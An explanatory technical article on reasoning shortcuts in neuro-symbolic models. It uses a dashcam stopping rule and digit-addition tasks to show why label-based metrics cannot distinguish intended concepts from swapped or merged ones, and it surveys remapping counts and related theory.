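# Which evaluation metrics can show whether a model learned the intended concepts

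## Concepts, labels and reasoning shortcuts

Some machine-learning models reach an answer in two steps. Given a photograph from a car's dashboard camera, such a model first predicts a few properties that a person would recognise, such as whether a pedestrian is present or the traffic light is red. It then infers from these whether the car should stop. The properties are the model's *concepts*, and the final answer is its *label*. Such models are appealing largely because anyone who doubts the answer "stop" can look up which concepts led to it.

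A model can label every photograph correctly even if it learned the wrong concepts. For example, its "red light" concept may respond to pedestrians. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. The usual classifier scores are computed only by comparing predicted labels with true labels, so other measurements are needed to distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, and it is not obvious which ones could do this.

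### Models in two parts

In words, the diagram of such a model runs:

input → concept extractor → concepts → inference layer → label

The *concept extractor* is a neural network that maps the input to predicted concepts, usually with a probability for each. The *inference layer* maps these concepts to a label. In a *neuro-symbolic predictor*, people write the inference layer in advance as logical or arithmetic rules. These rules are the model's *prior knowledge*, and only the extractor is trained.

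Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), an overview of the subject, give a small driving example. The rule is to stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. For one image the extractor outputs a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. One common kind of inference layer computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it:

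p(label | input) = Σ p(label | concepts) × p(concepts | input)

where the sum runs over every combination of concepts. If the concepts are independent given the image, a red light without a pedestrian has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, a pedestrian without a red light 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and both together 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The probability of "stop" is therefore 0.92. (The green light drops out, since the rule does not mention it.) Other designs replace probability with fuzzy logic, or penalise the network during training when its outputs break the rules. They can disagree about uncertain concepts. Once the extractor is certain, they all arrive at the label that ordinary logic gives.

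A *concept bottleneck model* has the same two parts but learns both from data. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis from knee x-rays via ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and another that identifies 200 bird species via 112 attributes, such as wing colour. A radiologist who thinks the "bone spur" in an x-ray is an artefact can overwrite that concept and see how the grade changes.

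Koh and colleagues trained on x-rays that were each annotated with clinical concepts as well as a grade. Neuro-symbolic predictors are usually trained without concept annotations. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) write in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that "only supervision on the labels" is normally available. Annotating every concept in every image is expensive, and many researchers regard learning without such annotations as an advantage of the approach. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast with concept bottleneck models in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. Without concept annotations, training adjusts the extractor until the labels are correct, and the concepts can take any values that produce those labels.

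A variable's name does not constrain what the extractor learns to put there, so a rule about a variable named `pedestrian` may actually be about something other than pedestrians. This is easy to miss because in an ordinary computer program the variable would stand for what the rule's writer intended.

### How a shortcut fits the data

The standard illustration uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, a programming language that connects neural networks to probabilistic logic, trained a model on pairs of digit images whose only label was their sum. The concepts are the two digits and the prior knowledge is addition. The overview by Marconato and colleagues cuts this task down to two training examples:

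- an image of a 4 and an image of a 5, with the label 9
- an image of a 3 and an image of a 2, with the label 5

In the intended solution, the extractor reads each image as the digit it shows. But suppose it reads the 2 as a 4, the 3 as a 1, the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6. The first pair then becomes 3 + 6 = 9 and the second becomes 1 + 4 = 5, so both labels are correct even though all four digits are wrong.

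This mapping is one of many that fit the data. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so sixty readings of the four images fit perfectly, and fifty-nine of them are shortcuts.

This particular mapping goes undetected because the training set is tiny. Another example with a 4 and a 2, labelled 6, would expose it, since the mapping gives 3 + 4 = 7. More data does not always help, though, and in one driving case it cannot.

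The driving task comes from the BDD-OIA dataset. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, selected 22,924 five-second video clips of busy streets and had crowd workers annotate each with the actions open to the driver and the reasons for them. There are four actions (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and 21 reasons. In the paper's opening illustration, a car slows at an intersection because the light is red and people are crossing. Research on shortcuts treats the reasons as concepts and the actions as labels. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes the usual version of the dataset, which has about 16,000 frames for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,500 for testing.

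If the only rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, an extractor that always mistakes each for the other still yields "stop" when either is present and "go" when neither is. A larger dataset would not expose the mistake, even if it included every combination of lights and pedestrians, because swapping the two concepts never changes the rule's output.

### A running example

We can work out how different metrics behave on a small example of 100 dashcam frames. Forty show neither a pedestrian nor a red light, 30 show only a red light, 20 show only a pedestrian, and 10 show both. The rule is to stop if either is present, so it gives "stop" for 60 frames and "go" for 40.

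Three extractors serve as examples. The *intended solution* predicts the true concepts. The *swapped solution* predicts a red light for a pedestrian and a pedestrian for a red light. The *merged solution* predicts a red light for either object and never predicts a pedestrian.

| What the frame shows | Frames | Intended solution | Swapped solution | Merged solution | Label from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
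| Neither | 40 | neither | neither | neither | go |
| Red light only | 30 | red light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian only | 20 | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| Both | 10 | both | both | red light | stop |

Each of the three solution columns lists a function from true concepts to predicted concepts, called the solution's *concept remapping*. For the intended solution, this function is the identity, which maps everything to itself. A dataset's *support* is the set of combinations of true concepts that occur in it. Here all four possible combinations occur, so missing combinations can't explain either shortcut.

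The swapped solution loses no information, so anyone who knew about the swap could undo it by exchanging the two names. With the merged solution, nobody could tell from the output alone whether a frame showed a light, a person or both.

Real labels contain mistakes, so the example includes some too. The recorded label is "go" in 6 of the 60 frames where the rule gives "stop", and "stop" in 4 of the 40 frames where the rule gives "go", an error rate of 10% in each class. These mistakes are the same whichever extractor is tested, and even the intended solution agrees with only 90 of the 100 recorded labels. Without this noise, some scores would have little to measure. Calibration, for instance, measures whether a model that is 90% confident is right 90% of the time, and a model that is always certain and always right is a poor test of it.

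### Where the idea came from

The longer DeepProbLog paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), reported several shortcuts before they had a name. In one task, the model received three images of digits, and its only supervision was that the third digit was the sum of the first two. The network quickly learned to read every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 is a valid sum. In another task, two networks had to classify a pair of coins as heads or tails when the only label was whether the coins matched. Of 100 runs without extra annotation, 11 reached the expected solution and 33 reached a different one that fitted the logic equally well, for example with heads and tails inverted. The other 56 did not solve the task. On a simplified poker task, training failed in 4 of 10 runs. Some of these runs swapped queens and aces, and others read both queens and kings as kings,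 so concepts were swapped or merged as in the earlier examples.

A related failure occurred in SATNet, a logic solver built as a neural-network layer and known for solving Sudoku puzzles from images. In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and Lipson (2020) removed the intermediate labels that identified individual digits, and test accuracy fell to 0%. Symbol grounding is the problem of how a symbol comes to stand for something in perception. In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) restored full accuracy with a pre-training step that needs no digit labels. SATNet's failure was easier to detect than a true reasoning shortcut because its answers were wrong too, which showed in the test accuracy.

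The term "reasoning shortcuts" dates from February 2023. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) trained models on a sequence of tasks and found that a model given the rules could still learn concepts with unintended meanings. They proved that a model fits its training labels as well as possible exactly when its predicted concepts satisfy the rules for every training example. The true concepts satisfy the rules, but very often other concepts do too.

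A month later, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) wrote in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* that most of the field believed prior knowledge was enough to ensure good concepts and attributed any problems to "learning artifacts". They argued against this view. Later that year, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* treated shortcuts systematically. It defines a shortcut as a distribution over concepts that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training labels but differs from the true distribution. Training for longer will not remove such a shortcut, because it already fits the training labels as well as possible.

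The overview by Marconato and colleagues brought the scattered results together. It appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026. The theory is still developing. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding all assignments that meet a list of conditions. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) studies the symmetries among the solutions.

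### What depends on the right concepts

The most immediate problem with the swapped solution is that it can give a wrong explanation for a correct label. Given a frame with a pedestrian and no traffic light, it correctly outputs "stop" but gives a red light as the reason. Correcting the concepts can then make matters worse. Koh and colleagues note that overwriting a concept is valid only to the extent that the predicted concepts align with the true ones. If a safety operator sees the false red light and reasonably deletes it, but changes nothing else, neither concept is active and the rule gives "go" with a person in the road.

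Reasoning shortcuts also make concept extractors harder to reuse. An extractor takes substantial resources to train, and part of the case for the two-part design is that the same extractor can be used with new rules. The standard example is an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people. If its extractor confuses people with red lights, it may fail to stop for them. The confusion can also spread to new concepts. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes retraining the faulty driving model on a task with stop signs, where the extractor may learn to treat stop signs and its "red light" as the same thing. In their experiments on task sequences, Marconato and colleagues used a model that had to decide whether two objects were the same colour. The first task had only grey and red objects and the second only green and blue ones, so a model could succeed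 at both with two colour concepts for four colours. If grey and green share a concept, the model will wrongly answer "same" when a later task pairs a grey object with a green one.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network has some property for all inputs. A property such as "the car slows down for stop signs" is hard to state in terms of pixels, so *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses a second network, trained to detect stop signs, to represent the concept. Whenever the detector outputs "yes", the driving network must output "decelerate". The proof is therefore only as reliable as the detector. If the swapped solution's pedestrian concept were used as the detector, a proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would actually show that it stops for red lights. The merged solution's pedestrian concept never fires,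 so any driving network would satisfy "if there is a pedestrian, stop" and pass verification, even one that never brakes.

A model with a shortcut can still be useful. Marconato and colleagues state in their overview that shortcuts are not an issue when accurate, rule-abiding labels are the only goal. If the car in the running example will only apply this one stopping rule, to the same mix of streets, and nobody will read its explanations, the swapped solution is as good as the intended one, and checking its concepts would cost money without changing any decision.

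## Why every score computed on labels is the same for both solutions

In the running example, all three extractors lead to the same label on every frame, so any score computed from those labels is the same for all three. Equal accuracy alone would not guarantee this. Such agreement is not limited to small examples, because training pushes every model that fits the data well towards the same label probabilities without determining which concepts produce them.

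### The maximum-likelihood theorem

Neuro-symbolic predictors usually learn by maximum likelihood, which means that training adjusts the extractor until the recorded labels receive as much probability as possible. Write x for an input, y for its recorded label, f for the concept extractor and β for the inference layer. Then f(x) is the predicted distribution over concept combinations, and β(f(x)) is the resulting distribution over labels. Training looks for the f with the highest average of

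log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that β(f(x)) assigns to y. A star marks the true versions: f\* returns the true concepts, and β\* describes how labels really arise from concepts.

The overview by Marconato and colleagues states the central result for unlimited data. A predictor reaches maximum likelihood if and only if

β(f(x)) = β\*(f\*(x)) for almost every input x.

"Almost every" allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. The theorem assumes completeness, which means that the label depends on the input only through the concepts. Labels can still be noisy under this assumption. In the running example, it would fail if annotators made more mistakes at night, because the label would then also depend on darkness, which is not one of the concepts.

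The reason behind the theorem is short. The average log-likelihood splits into two parts:

average log p(y | x) = − (average mismatch) − (average entropy)

The entropy measures how unpredictable the recorded label is even when its true probabilities are known, and it does not depend on the extractor. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label distribution and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The likelihood is therefore highest exactly when the mismatch is zero on almost every input. Marconato and colleagues use a bound of the same form in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, with the true concepts in place of the inputs.

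The 2023 theorem from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* covers a finite training set whose labels all obey the rules. It requires only that the predicted concepts satisfy the rules for every training example. The newer version allows for noise and unlimited data, but its conclusion about concepts is no stronger. The extractor f appears in the condition only inside β, so the condition constrains the concepts only as far as the inference layer distinguishes between them.

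### Many extractors reach the same optimum

Suppose the inference layer sends two different concept distributions to the same label distribution. Then a predictor can match the true labels perfectly without matching the true concepts. This is the non-identifiability corollary, and the overview proves it by building such a predictor:

1. Take two different concept distributions, p and p′, with β\*(p) = β\*(p′), where p is the true one for some of the inputs.
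2. Define a new extractor f that copies f\* everywhere, except that it outputs p′ wherever f\* outputs p.
3. The label distribution is unchanged on every input, so by the theorem f reaches maximum likelihood. Its concepts are wrong wherever p was right.

In the running example, p can be "pedestrian only" and p′ can be "red light only". Replacing p with p′ gives an extractor that reads lone pedestrians as red lights and is otherwise correct. Also replacing "both" with "red light only" gives the merged solution. Exchanging "pedestrian only" and "red light only" gives the swapped solution.

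The rule maps three concept combinations to "stop" and one to "go". An extractor can map each of the three "stop" combinations to any of the same three, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 concept remappings give perfect labels, and 26 of them are shortcuts. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* gives the general formula, in which a label that follows from m combinations contributes a factor of mᵐ. Marconato and colleagues tested this on three bits labeled by parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd. Each label follows from four combinations, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 optimal remappings, one of which is correct. The small network they trained on the labels learned a wrong remapping. They then added a term that rewards concepts from which a second network can reconstruct the input. This reduced the number of optimal remappings to 576, but the network again learned a wrong one.

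Symmetry in the rules, like that between pedestrians and red lights, explains many of these cases. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* gives modulo arithmetic as another example, where a model can shift all the values around the circle together. The merged solution is not a symmetry in this sense because it cannot be reversed, but a relabelling only has to leave the output of the rules unchanged, and this one does. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) writes this condition as β(α(c)) = β(c), where α relabels the concepts and β applies the rules.

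Extractors can also mix these solutions. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* shows that, with probabilistic logic, any weighted average of optimal concept distributions is also optimal, so two optimal remappings give infinitely many optimal distributions. For a lone pedestrian, an extractor could put half its probability on "pedestrian only" and half on "red light only", and the label would still be right.

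*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to models that learn the inference layer as well as the concepts, where the ambiguity remains. One of its tasks is to say whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. Even with the correct rule supplied, a model can replace each digit with its remainder after division by 2, so every even digit becomes 0 and every odd digit becomes 1. This changes neither the parity of the sum nor the label likelihood. If the model also learns the rule, it can combine wrong concepts with a wrong rule that together give the correct labels, which adds further solutions with the same likelihood.

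### Accuracy, likelihood, calibration and F1

To compute scores for the running example, each frame needs a label probability. A strict rule would give its own label probability 1. Ten of the recorded labels would then have probability 0, and the log-likelihood would be minus infinity. So let the inference layer give 0.9 to the label that follows from the rule and 0.1 to the other. This matches the 10% error rate in the recorded labels, so all three extractors reach the optimum described by the theorem. They also share this table of counts:

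| | Recorded "stop" | Recorded "go" |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted "stop" | 54 | 6 |
| Predicted "go" | 4 | 36 |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that agree with the recorded label:

accuracy = (54 + 36) / 100 = 0.90

Log loss is the average negative log-likelihood. With n frames, it is

log loss = − (1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The predicted probability of the recorded label is 0.9 for ninety frames and 0.1 for the other ten, so the average negative log probability is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.325. Held-out log-likelihood is the same quantity with the sign reversed, computed on frames not used in training. The value 0.325 is also the entropy of the label noise, so no predictor can score lower on average over new frames. All three extractors achieve this minimum.

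Expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

where the sum runs over the bins B. In the example every prediction has confidence 0.9, so there is a single bin. Ninety per cent of its predictions are right, and the error is 0. This zero follows from the theorem. A model at maximum likelihood has the true label probabilities, so its label confidence is correct by construction, including when its concepts are wrong.

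Per-class F1 is popular where some labels are rare, because high accuracy on a common label cannot hide failure on a rare one. For each class it uses the true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For "stop" this gives 108 / (108 + 6 + 4) = 0.915, and for "go" 72 / (72 + 4 + 6) = 0.878. Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes, here 0.897. On BDD-OIA, researchers average the F1 scores of the four driving actions this way. All these values are the same for the intended, swapped and merged solutions because each formula uses only the recorded and predicted labels.

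Trained models behave much as the theory suggests. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* describes tests of three types of neuro-symbolic predictor on a small version of digit addition, with the digits 0 to 4 and only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A model that gets all these sums right must read 0 and 1 correctly, but it can read 2, 3 and 4 either correctly or as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. All three predictors labelled at least 90% of the test examples correctly but got only about 43% of the concepts right. Their calibration error was 0.01 or 0.02 on labels and about 0.7 on concepts. The paper concludes that "label uncertainty is not a useful indicator" of shortcuts. On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog reached a macro F1 of 72% on the actions and 34% on the concepts.

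### Fresh data, other scores and finer splits

The intended and swapped solutions also tie on any new test set with the same support. The swapped solution has not memorised its training data, and it responds to red lights and pedestrians in new frames as reliably as the intended solution does, but under the wrong names. Testing on new frames is the standard defence against memorisation. An extractor that had memorised the ten wrong records could score 100 out of 100 on the original frames, but its accuracy would fall on new ones.

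A larger test set does not distinguish the solutions, and neither does a larger training set. More test data reduces the sampling error in each score, but the true difference between the scores is zero, so it only makes the estimate of that difference more precise. Even an unusual mix of frames would not help, because the three extractors agree on all four concept combinations.

Other scores don't distinguish the extractors either. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of "stop" and the outcome (1 for "stop", 0 for "go"). It is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 for all three extractors. Ranking scores use only the order of the predictions. The best known is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "stop" frame receives a higher score than a randomly chosen "go" frame, with ties counting half. It is 0.894 for all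 three.

A more promising idea is to split label accuracy by what each frame really shows. For example, one could collect the 30 frames that contain a pedestrian and check how often the model predicts "stop". If the annotation mistakes are spread evenly, the model matches the recorded label in 27 of the 30 frames with each of the three extractors. This shows that the car stops for pedestrians under the current rule, but not that the pedestrian concept makes it stop. The split also requires annotating the pedestrians in each frame, and comparing those annotations directly with the predicted concepts would be more informative.

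Editing the images has the same problem. If someone paints the pedestrian out of a pedestrian-only frame, the label should change from "stop" to "go", and it does with all three extractors because the edited frame shows neither object.

These ties matter most when choosing between models. People often train several times with different settings or random starting points and keep the model with the lowest validation loss. If that loss depends only on labels, the intended solution has no advantage. In the DeepProbLog coin experiment, only one in four of the runs that solved the task had reached the expected solution, and selecting by validation loss cannot improve these odds. Stopping training early or searching over learning rates does not help either, as long as the same loss is used to select the model. When tuning its ensembles, BEARS added a second criterion, how strongly the member models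 disagreed, which had to be measured on the concepts.

### When the equality is only approximate

The equality is exact at the optimum and on the support. Outside the support, the theorem does not constrain the label probabilities, so two optimal models can give different labels there. The corollary also assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the constructed extractor. A network that has to read each digit image separately cannot represent every such extractor, and sometimes it cannot represent any of the wrong ones.

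Trained networks also fall short of the optimum. A macro F1 of 72% on BDD-OIA is far enough below it that two models can differ substantially in their label scores. The theorem is consistent with such differences but doesn't explain what causes them.

The type of inference layer also matters, but only when the concepts are uncertain. Suppose an extractor responds to a lone pedestrian with 0.5 for "red light" and 0.5 for "pedestrian". A probabilistic layer that treats the two as independent gives a 0.25 chance that neither is present, so the rule calls for a stop with probability 0.75. Fuzzy logic uses degrees of truth and has several versions of "or". One takes the larger of the two values, which makes "stop" true to degree 0.5. Another adds them and caps the result at 1, which makes "stop" fully true. The extractor's output therefore fits a "stop" label perfectly under the capped version,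 but not under the probabilistic layer or the version that takes the larger value. According to the overview, an uncertain concept distribution can be a shortcut for one type of layer and not for another.

None of this separates the swapped or merged solution from the intended one, because all three extractors are certain about their concepts. A probabilistic layer penalises the undecided extractor in the example, but the extractor can remove the penalty by committing to either concept. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, predictors that treat concepts as independent commit to one possible reading without evidence for preferring it. A better label score may therefore show that a model has become more decisive, but not whether it decided correctly.

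The equation in the theorem does not strictly describe predictors trained with the Semantic Loss, a penalty for outputs that are unlikely to satisfy the rules. At test time, these networks output labels directly, without using a rule to compute them from the concepts. According to the overview, shortcuts with certain concepts still behave in essentially the same way in these models.

### Whether small differences carry a hint

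One could object that real models rarely tie exactly, and that the model with slightly more accurate labels may also tend to have slightly better concepts.

Label scores can favour the swapped solution over an extractor that names nearly everything correctly. Suppose an extractor reads 98 of the 100 frames correctly but misses the pedestrian in the other two, both of which show only a pedestrian and have the recorded label "stop". Its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.88 and its log loss rises from 0.325 to 0.369. The swapped solution, which detects every object but misnames it, keeps its 0.90 and 0.325, so it would score better on a validation set. In a task like this, label scores depend on how reliably the model detects objects, whatever names it gives them.

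The experimental evidence on this question is indirect, but it doesn't support the objection. The BEARS experiments include a puzzle about coloured shapes, in which the model must decide whether a third image follows a pattern shared by two others. The researchers gave DeepProbLog a growing number of concept annotations, chosen by different methods. Concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 annotations with one method, but levelled off at around 75% with the others. Label accuracy was high in every case.

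As a second comparison, the table shows calibration errors (lower is better) in the digit-addition experiments with and without a method called bears. This method trains several extractors that all fit the labels but predict different concepts, then averages the extractors. Logic Tensor Networks are predictors based on fuzzy logic.

| Predictor | Label calibration error | Concept calibration error |
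|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| DeepProbLog with bears | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Semantic Loss with bears | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Logic Tensor Networks with bears | 0.06 | 0.36 |

For two of the three predictors, the version with better concept calibration has worse label calibration, so choosing by label calibration would select the version that is more overconfident about its concepts. For the third, the label scores are equal, so they don't help with the choice. These results come from only one dataset, and a model with better concept calibration is more appropriately uncertain about its concepts but doesn't necessarily get more of them right.

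A theorem by Yang and colleagues (2024), restated in the overview, explains why no general rule of thumb is available. It concerns knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out. In the running example, "stop" rules out one combination and "go" rules out three, so without label noise the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. The maximum is 3, reached when every label leaves a single combination. Whenever the value is below the maximum, some extractor has zero label loss and an unlimited concept loss, so even a perfect label loss puts no upper limit on the concept loss. "Unlimited" is less extreme than it sounds, because log loss becomes infinite as soon as a model is certain of something false.

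In other tasks, lower label error does tighten the limit on concept error, though slowly. Marconato and colleagues also describe a result by Wang and colleagues (2023) for models that apply the same network separately to each of k inputs. Suppose that when all k inputs share a value, the rules give a different label for each value. Addition meets this condition, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 all have different sums. Then, as the label error approaches zero, the concept error is at most of the order of the label error raised to the power 1/k. For two digits this is a square root, so a label error of 1% is compatible with a concept error of around 10%, multiplied by some constant. This limit doesn't apply if the label is whether two bits differ, because 0 and 0 give the same label as 1 and 1. A model can then get every label right while reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

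## When correct labels do guarantee correct concepts

For some tasks, a model that fits the labels perfectly must also have the right concepts. Whether this holds depends on the task's rules, its data and the kind of extractor, so engineers can check it before training.

Suppose the rule is y = 2a + b, where a and b are bits. Each label from 0 to 3 comes from a single pair of bits. A label of 2, for example, means that a is 1 and b is 0. An extractor that leads to the right label has therefore read both bits correctly. With the stopping rule from the running example, y = a or b, a label of 1 fits three pairs of bits, so 27 remappings give perfect labels.

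To use the first rule on the dashcam frames, annotators would have to label each frame as neither object, red light only, pedestrian only, or both, which means annotating the concepts themselves. Most useful labels carry less information than the concepts behind them, and it takes some work to determine whether predicting those labels correctly guarantees correct concepts.

### Counting the remappings that fit

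In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues measure the ambiguity of a task by counting. Write α for a concept remapping, β for the rules, and A for the set of remappings that the extractor can represent. The number of remappings that give perfect labels is

N = Σ 1[β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c in the support]

where the sum runs over every α in A, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The intended solution always meets the condition, so the task has N − 1 shortcuts. When N is 1, correct labels guarantee correct concepts on the support.

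The formula counts only *deterministic* shortcuts, in which the extractor is certain of its concepts. It also assumes that each image determines its true concepts, which fails if a van hides the pedestrian, and that each combination of concepts has exactly one label.

The XOR of two bits shows how much the extractor matters. XOR is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same, so 00 and 11 share one label, and 01 and 10 share the other. An extractor that sees both bits at once can map each of the four pairs to either pair with the same label. This means 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 remappings give correct labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

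Suppose instead that each bit has its own image and the same network reads both images, one at a time. This network can only keep the bit, flip it, always answer 0 or always answer 1. The two constant answers make every pair look equal, so they get some labels wrong. Keeping the bit gets every label right. Flipping it does too, because two flipped bits differ exactly when the originals do, so flipping is the only shortcut left.

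With three bits and the same network, that shortcut disappears too, because flipping all three bits changes the parity. For example, it turns 000, which has even parity, into 111, which has odd parity.

Marconato and colleagues compared such counts with trained models. They used three-bit XOR and the addition of two handwritten digits, with every combination of concepts in the training data. For each type of predictor, they trained models from new random starting points until 30 had a likelihood of at least 0.95. When the extractor saw the whole input at once, every XOR model learned a shortcut. On addition, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the Semantic Loss models and all the Logic Tensor Networks learned one. When the extractor was restricted to reading each bit or digit separately, no model of any type learned a shortcut on either task.

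The count explains the result for addition. The training data contain pairs of equal digits. If one network reads both images of a digit c, it gives them the same reading, and the two readings add up to the correct sum, 2c, only if each is c.

### What changes the count

The formula contains the rules β, the support and the set A. The training objective also matters because it determines which remappings count as optimal. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues name the same four factors as the causes of shortcuts. Changing any one of them can change whether correct labels guarantee correct concepts for a task.

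A second set of rules over the same concepts can remove shortcuts that the first allows. One task in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* has only the sums 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. A model can satisfy all three by reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. If it must also predict the products, this reading fails on the second pair, where it gives 1 × 1 = 1 instead of 0 × 2 = 0. Under the Semantic Loss, the label F1 was above 99% with or without the products, but the concept F1 was 0% for sums alone and 99.8% for both.

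The support has a similar effect. Another of their addition tasks has only eight sums, four between even digits and four between odd ones:

- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12

This task is ambiguous even when the same network reads every digit. Once the reading of 6 is fixed, the four even sums determine the readings of 0, 2, 4 and 8. Reading 6 as any digit from 1 to 6 keeps the other four between 0 and 9, so there are six ways to read the even digits. There are also six ways to read the odd digits, which makes 36 remappings, of which 35 are shortcuts. (Marconato and colleagues give 7 × 7 = 49 remappings, but a seventh reading would need a digit below 0 or above 9.) One shortcut adds 5 to every digit and drops the tens, so 4 becomes 9 and 8 becomes 3. The label for 4 + 8 is still right because 9 + 3 is also 12.

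The training objective can rule out remappings that the labels allow. For example, a penalty for failing to reconstruct the input excludes remappings that give two different combinations the same reading. In the running example, it would cut the 27 remappings to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. It would exclude the merged solution but not the swapped one, which loses no information.

For real tasks, the number of optimal remappings quickly becomes too large to mean much. For BDD-OIA, which has 21 concepts, Marconato and colleagues count the optimal remappings with an unrestricted extractor and get a number with more than 900 digits.

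### Counting with a logic solver

The mᵐ formula gives the count when the extractor is unrestricted and the data contain every combination. The formula does not hold when the extractor is restricted, and trying every remapping takes too long because the number of remappings grows exponentially.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) offers a tool for this case called countrss, part of rsbench, a collection of tasks and metrics for studying shortcuts. The tool represents a remapping as a table of zeros and ones, and turns the requirement that every training example gets its correct label into a logical formula about the table's entries. Each solution of the formula is one remapping that fits. A *model counter*, a program that counts the solutions of logical formulas, then counts these remappings, exactly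 for small tasks and approximately for large ones. The tool requires no training and handles every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA, which does not meet the two assumptions behind the formula.

Bortolotti and colleagues use two rules on three bits, AND and XOR, to show that the number of shortcuts depends on both the rule and the training data. With all eight bit combinations in the data, they report 6 shortcuts for AND and 24 for XOR. With a single training example, XOR has 192 shortcuts, and AND has 48 if the example's label is 1 and 336 if it is 0.

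These figures appear to include the intended solution. Bortolotti and colleagues treat a task as affected by shortcuts if "the count is larger than 1", which makes sense only if the intended solution is counted. A direct count that includes it gives the same figures. Suppose each predicted bit depends on exactly one true bit. The three predicted bits can then follow the three true bits in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and each can keep its bit, flip it, always be 0, or always be 1. That makes 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 384 candidates. With full data, XOR rules out constant bits and requires an even number of flips, which leaves 6 × 4 = 24. AND requires every bit to be kept, which leaves 6. A single XOR example excludes half of the candidates, leaving 192. The two single-example counts for AND also match, at 48 and 384 − 48 = 336. Subtracting the intended solution from the full-data counts leaves 5 shortcuts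 for AND and 23 for XOR.

All five AND shortcuts only mix up the positions of the bits, for example by reporting the first bit as the second. They disappear if the extractor reads each bit from a separate image. The table gives the number of remappings that fit under different restrictions, assuming full support. The counts include the intended solution.

| Rule | Sees everything at once | One true bit per predicted bit, in any order | Own network for each bit | Same network for every bit |
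|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit OR | 27 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-bit XOR | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Three-bit AND | 823,543 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-bit XOR | 65,536 | 24 | 4 | 1 |

For the stopping rule in the first row, the two remappings in the second column are the intended solution and the swapped one. The merged solution is missing because its "red light" depends on both objects, which the second column's restriction rules out. Each count is valid only if its assumption about what the network can do is correct. A real extractor takes the whole dashcam frame as input, so the first column is the relevant one for it.

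### Extractors that are not certain

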